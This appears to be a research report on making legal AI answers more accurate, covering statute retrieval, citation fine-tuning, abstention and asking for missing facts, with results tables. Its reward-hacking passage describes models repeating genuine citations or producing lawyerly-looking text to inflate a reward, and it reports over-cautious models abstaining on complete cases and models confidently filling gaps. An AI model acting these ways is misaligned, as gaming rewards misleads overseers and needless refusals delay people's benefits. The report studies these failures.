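Experts also need to see the user's question. A lawyer who sees only the sentence "You have 30 days to appeal" and the text of Rule 4(a)(1)(A) could easily approve the answer, just as a model judge might.

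## What reduces the errors

In the Veterans Affairs example, a search may return only paragraph (a)(1)(A) of Rule 4, which names paragraph (B) as an exception. A system that followed this reference would retrieve the 60-day rule before answering.

Two simpler remedies have done little. Mishra and colleagues warned models about common reasoning errors, but accuracy barely changed. In the AI Act contest, telling systems to reconsider left average accuracy about the same. Supplying the right statutes by hand did reduce false citations in the Japanese bar exam study, but a system in real use has to find the statutes itself.

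### Following references between provisions

Chae and colleagues built a search that follows references in South Korean fire safety law, where an act sets out general duties and decrees, rules and technical standards supply the details. A question often resembles the wording of one provision when the answer depends on another. One question about windowless floors, for instance, depends on a separate definition of floor area.

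The researchers divided 131 laws and regulations into 4,467 provisions and recorded which ones cite which. The search has three steps:

1. An ordinary search scores each provision by how close its meaning is to the question.
2. Each of the top results passes part of its score to the provisions it cites. It passes on less if it cites many provisions, or if many provisions cite the target.
3. The system adds this bonus to the original scores and sorts the results again.

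The new score is *S* + *β* × *B* × (1 − *S*), where *S* is the original score, *B* is the bonus and *β* sets how much references count. Suppose the windowless-floor definition scores 0.8 and cites two provisions. One is the floor-area rule, which scores 0.3 and is cited by five provisions in all. With *β* at 0.5, the rule's score rises to about 0.44. If 200 provisions cited it, the score would rise only to 0.35. The bonus shrinks as citations increase, which keeps very general provisions from crowding out the useful ones.

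The researchers tested the search on 876 questions people had sent to the National Fire Agency. The table shows the share of relevant provisions among the first results for each of the two models used to compare meanings.

| Search | First 10 results | First 50 results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 48.7% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3, following references | 53.3% | 73.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| BGE-M3, following references | 54.7% | 74.6% |

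Following references always helped, but by less than 2 points with the better model. Switching from Qwen3 to BGE-M3 improved the first ten results slightly more than following references did. Even the best search missed a quarter of the relevant provisions in its first 50 results, so a system also needs a way to handle the provisions it misses.

To test this, the researchers generated 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each require two linked provisions. In one condition, they withheld the second provision, offered the option "cannot be determined" and told the models to choose it if the evidence was insufficient.

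| Model | Right with both provisions | Chose "cannot be determined" with one withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Exaone 3.5 7.8B | 82% | 52% |
| HyperClovaX 14B | 84% | 43% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79% | 51% |
| Qwen3 32B | 86% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 72% |

The models therefore gave a definite answer to between 28% and 57% of the questions that the supplied text could not settle. Some of those answers were probably right, because the same models answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly with no documents. But a user could not have told which answers came from the supplied text and which from the model's memory.

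Finding linked provisions can prevent overextension when the missing text is an exception or a definition, but it does little to prevent gap-filling when the search fails. The main drawback is the work of building and updating the record of references. In Korea, official hyperlinks supplied many of these references, but the researchers had to write software to find references within the same act, and about 2% of provisions contained tables or formulas that existed only as images.

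### Training for accurate citations

A developer can also train a model to cite the law correctly without a search. Hu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering*, did this with small models and Chinese law. They assembled about 16,000 questions, most from an existing collection, and had GPT-4 Turbo draft the answers. Software checked each cited statute against a database of real ones, and GPT-4 Turbo then revised the draft to match the closest real statute.

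In the first stage of training, the model learned to imitate these answers. In the second, it learned from pairs of answers to prefer a good one to one of its own faulty ones. After each round, the researchers dropped the questions the model now answered well, so later rounds concentrated on the hard ones.

The models answered 1,988 civil and criminal questions and were scored on three measures. A cited statute counted as correct only if its name, number and content all matched the reference. Language models scored the other two measures, the relevance of the statutes and the truthfulness of the answer's legal claims.

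| Model | Correct statutes | Relevance (out of 10) | Truthfulness (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4 9B, before training | 6.5% | 5.1 | 8.5 |
| GLM4 9B, after stage 1 | 26.9% | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| GLM4 9B, after stage 2 | 38.4% | 7.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 7.5% | 5.6 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, after stage 1 | 24.2% | 5.2 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2 7B, after stage 2 | 27.4% | 5.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 16.0% | 7.0 | 9.3 |

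The training clearly reduced false statutes, although more than 60% of the statutes the best model cited still failed the check. It improved the rest of the answer less. Qwen2's share of correct statutes tripled in the first stage, but the statutes it cited became less relevant. GPT-4o cited correct statutes less than half as often as the trained GLM4 but still made slightly more truthful claims. Apparently, a model can learn to recite statutes accurately without learning as well when they apply.

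Hu and colleagues also report that their training beat retrieval, but they compared only how closely the wording of the answers matched the reference answers. GPT-4 Turbo or a similar model drafted many of those reference answers and wrote the training answers, which gave the trained models an advantage in style. Retrieval also has a practical advantage when a statute changes, because the system's operator can replace the text in the database, whereas a model that answers from memory needs new training.

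A reward for citations can easily go wrong. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a legal model that was rewarded for the share of its statute citations that were authentic. The paper notes that a model can raise this share by repeating a genuine citation. For example, an answer that cites two real statutes and two invented ones scores 50%. If it cites each real statute four times, it scores 80%, because eight of its ten citations are authentic, but it still contains both invented ones.

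*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which researchers deliberately rewarded a model for features that make text look lawyerly, such as case citations, Latin terms and formal structure. The reward rose steadily while accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model had apparently stopped giving a usable yes or no in most of its answers.

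Training can also make a model less likely to say that something is missing. When Chae and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models further on legal text, both became more accurate when given complete documents or no documents, but worse at abstaining when a provision was missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a similar result from outside law, where training models to reason reduced their ability to abstain by an average of 24%.

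### Asking for the missing fact

In 2023, before most of these tests, Cheong, Xia and colleagues held workshops on how a chatbot should answer legal questions from people without legal training (*(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But*, 2024). The 20 participants were practicing lawyers, academics and law students, nearly all in the United States. They read realistic questions, many adapted from an online legal advice forum, and chose among seven kinds of response, ranging from a content warning alone to a recommended course of action.

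Nobody chose the content warning, and few wanted the chatbot to recommend actions. Most preferred an answer that explains the relevant law and helps the person work out which facts matter, with follow-up questions if necessary. They also wanted the chatbot to warn that its information is incomplete and that the conversation is not confidential the way a talk with a lawyer is.

Many participants drew a line between information and opinion. They would let a chatbot say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State, but not that someone who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking might be guilty of it. Applied strictly, this rule would also stop the chatbot from telling the person who lost to the Department of Veterans Affairs that they have 60 days, because that applies a rule to their case. Taranukhin and Shwartz would want the chatbot to state the deadline. Their position seems better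 for deadlines, where the rule is clear and a person who gets only general information may miss the date. Participants who used AI more were also more open to detailed, personal answers.

The advice that chatbots should ask users questions has held up better. A chatbot that doesn't ask has to guess which country's law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that chatbots infer this partly from the language of the user's question and can get it wrong in an otherwise plausible answer. Someone in Texas who asks in Spanish about an eviction could get an answer based on another country's law.

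Taranukhin and colleagues developed *InfoGatherer* (2026) to ask for such facts before answering. It uses Dempster–Shafer theory, a way of representing uncertainty that can leave some belief uncommitted. Suppose someone asks only how long they have to appeal a federal civil judgment. The system could assign 0.2 to "30 days" and 0.8 to "either 30 or 60", since it has no evidence about the opponent. With ordinary probabilities, it would have to divide that 0.8 between the two periods. The large uncommitted share is a signal to ask about the opponent, and if the user replies "Veterans Affairs", all the belief moves to 60 days. Taranukhin's slides, *Strategic Information Gathering in Legal AI*, report that the method answered more questions successfully and kept the conversations efficient.

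Strong general models still have trouble asking useful questions. *LexPilot* (2026), a test based on Chinese civil cases, gave models an incomplete account and up to two chances to ask for details. A model succeeded if at least one request was relevant to the central issue and answerable from the facts of the case. The best model, Claude Opus 5, failed in 26% of consultations. The prompt required the models to ask something, so this figure doesn't include cases in which a model would have answered without asking.

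### What caution costs

Officials often have to ask for more facts before deciding a claim for unemployment benefits. For *Learning When Not to Decide*, Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) worked with Colorado's labor department to write 250 questions, and removed at least one crucial fact from 56% of them. Every system they tested received the relevant law and the department's guidance for its staff.

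In one example, a worker quit after the employer cut the hourly rate from $35 to $25. Colorado's guidance requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it. The description doesn't include whether the worker objected or whether the employer cut everyone's pay, so an official would have to ask.

The researchers first used a standard prompt, then one that told the models to answer "inconclusive" if critical information was missing. They also built a checklist system called SPEC, in which one copy of a model lists the legal requirements. A second compares each requirement with the facts and either quotes the passage that satisfies it or marks it as unaddressed. A third reviews this work and determines whether any gap is serious enough to prevent a decision.

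| System | Right when the facts were complete | Right when a crucial fact was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard prompt | 84% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, cautious prompt | 90% | 44% |
| Gemini 3, standard prompt | 90% | 15% |
| Gemini 3, cautious prompt | 88% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, standard prompt | 85% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2, cautious prompt | 68% | 90% |
| SPEC, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 89% |

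The checklist greatly reduced gap-filling. With the standard prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly decided 92% of the incomplete cases, compared with 11% under SPEC. The 92% figure is probably inflated, because the standard prompt asked for a "clear determination". With the cautious prompt, which is a fairer comparison, the same model still wrongly decided 56% of them.

The new prompt made GPT-5.2 too cautious. The model was right far more often on incomplete cases, but its accuracy on complete ones fell by 17 points. If both kinds of error count equally, the prompt improves overall accuracy only when more than about 22% of cases lack a crucial fact. In an office where only 10% do, it would lower overall accuracy from about 80% to 70%. Needless requests for information also delay payments to people who have lost their jobs.

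SPEC largely avoided this trade-off, but it required several model calls for each case. Merging its three roles into one reduced accuracy on incomplete cases from 89% to 75%, so the separate steps seem to matter. But Afane and colleagues designed both the system and the test, and they created the gaps by deleting facts from complete stories. Real files also contain vague or disputed facts, which are harder to put on a checklist.

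*Commit or Abstain?* tests what models do when the right authority is missing. Each of its 5,314 questions contains a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and the model has to pick the holding that the court attributed to that case. In 1,670 questions, the researcher replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

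The test also covers decision models, a type introduced in September 2026 that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious one, Jev, picked a wrong holding in only 30% of the questions where no correct holding was listed. But it also wrongly answered "none" to 26% of the questions where a correct holding was listed, while no generative model did so for more than 8%.

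Combining two models worked better than relying on either kind alone. When the system accepted an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash only if a decision model agreed, and otherwise sent the question to a person, the results changed as follows:

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini alone | Gemini plus decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 184 | 94 |
| Needless reviews by a person | 30 | 127 |

The pair therefore led to about one needless review for each wrong citation it avoided, and raised the computing bill by only about 1%. It would have no advantage if a wrong citation were no worse than a needless review, but if a wrong citation were five times as bad, the total harm from both would fall by more than a third. In a court filing, a wrong citation is surely more than five times as bad, since it can lead to a fine, while a review may take only minutes. But the researcher removed the right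 holding from 31% of the questions, and the pair would avoid fewer wrong citations per needless review where the right authority is seldom missing.

### Turning a statute into a program

Another way to stop a system from overlooking an exception is to write the rule as a program. Rule 4(a)(1) could begin like this:

1. If the United States, a federal agency, or a federal officer or employee sued over official acts is a party, the period is 60 days.
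2. If all the parties are known and none of them is on that list, the period is 30 days.
3. Otherwise, ask who the parties are.

A language model would read the user's message and enter the facts into a program, which would calculate the deadline. If the model enters the Department of Veterans Affairs as a federal agency, the program always returns 60 days. For a private company, it returns 30. If the user doesn't mention an opponent, the program prompts for one. It can't omit the exception for federal agencies or add a nonexistent extension for people without a lawyer.

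The program can still give a wrong answer if the model enters the wrong facts. If the model enters the department as a private organization, the program will always return 30 days. Some inputs also require a legal judgment. Before *Eisenstein*, nobody could have said with confidence whether the United States was a party to a False Claims Act case it had declined to join. Under a later paragraph, a judge can extend the deadline for "good cause", which no short program can define.

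The third line matters as much as the exception. If a programmer left that line out and made 30 days the default, the program would automate gap-filling. Afane and colleagues describe an automated benefits system in Michigan that falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. Its designers had given it no way to detect missing information.

Programs of this kind date from the 1980s, and many asked for a missing fact instead of guessing. They never spread widely, because experts had to translate each provision by hand and repeat the work when the law changed. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes having a language model do the translation. A proof checker, which accepts a conclusion only if every step follows from the stated rules, would then check the result, and the model would explain the proof in plain language.

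The proposal also uses the checker to train the model. The model writes several translations of the same provision, the checker scores them, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. This reward is harder to game than one based on citations or Latin. But a proof checker can confirm only that an answer follows from the program, not that the program matches the statute. A version of Rule 4 without the 60-day exception would still be consistent. To catch such mistakes, the proposal includes test cases taken from legal commentary and worked examples. A test with a federal agency as the opponent would expose the missing exception, but only if someone had thought to include that test.

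For short rules with clear conditions, such as deadlines and income limits, this approach could prevent most errors in which a model applies a rule too broadly because it misses an exception. How much it would help depends on how often models translate statutes and enter facts correctly.

### Checking by people

Courts have mostly responded by making the person who signs a filing responsible for its citations. The Supreme Court of Florida did this in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). Since June 15, 2026, any lawyer or self-represented person who signs a document also assures the court that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a judge can punish a violation with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

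On the day it adopted the rule, the court also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. Several had done so, and their requirements differed. The change makes sense because an invented case does the same harm whether it came from ChatGPT or a careless human assistant.

*Commit or Abstain?* reports that Texas has proposed that signers vouch for their citations, quotations and holdings, and that California's state bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that authorities exist and are accurate. A commentary in the NY Daily Record (2026) on a similar measure elsewhere found it surreal to see such an obvious duty in writing. Lawyers have long had this duty, but people without a lawyer may not know about it.

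Florida's wording deals most directly with fabrication and less clearly covers a real rule applied to the wrong facts. A brief that quotes Rule 4(a)(1)(A) accurately but misapplies its 30-day deadline to a case against a federal agency cites an authority that exists, and arguably cites it accurately. The older part of the Florida rule, which requires "good grounds" for the document, fits that error better, but the signer's honest belief is enough to meet it. The gap matters because misuse of real authority is common. In 933 of the 2,203 court matters (42%) on the tracker that *Commit or Abstain?* uses, someone cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

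Reading every source takes time. Taranukhin and Shwartz allow 20 to 40 minutes for the legal review of a difficult test question. Even at ten minutes per citation, a lawyer would need five hours to check a brief with 30 citations. That could use up much of the time the AI tool saved.

Opponents and court staff also have to do this work. Liu and colleagues tested automated checkers on 1,300 excerpts from briefs in which they had planted errors. The best checker reached an F1 score of 68.8%, and all of them did worst on misrepresented content, which also takes people the longest to check. Software can therefore do much of the search for invented cases, but people still have to read the cited cases to check that the brief represents them accurately.

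Much less is known about how many errors lawyers catch when they do check. Court records leave out the errors lawyers correct before filing. Afane and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can override a wrong output if the system clearly signals its uncertainty, but tend to rely too much on a confident one. A list of unresolved facts, like the one SPEC produces, might help a reviewer more than a general warning to check everything. Researchers could test this by giving lawyers briefs with planted errors and a realistic time limit, with and without such a list. The excerpts that Liu and colleagues prepared for software would be a good start.
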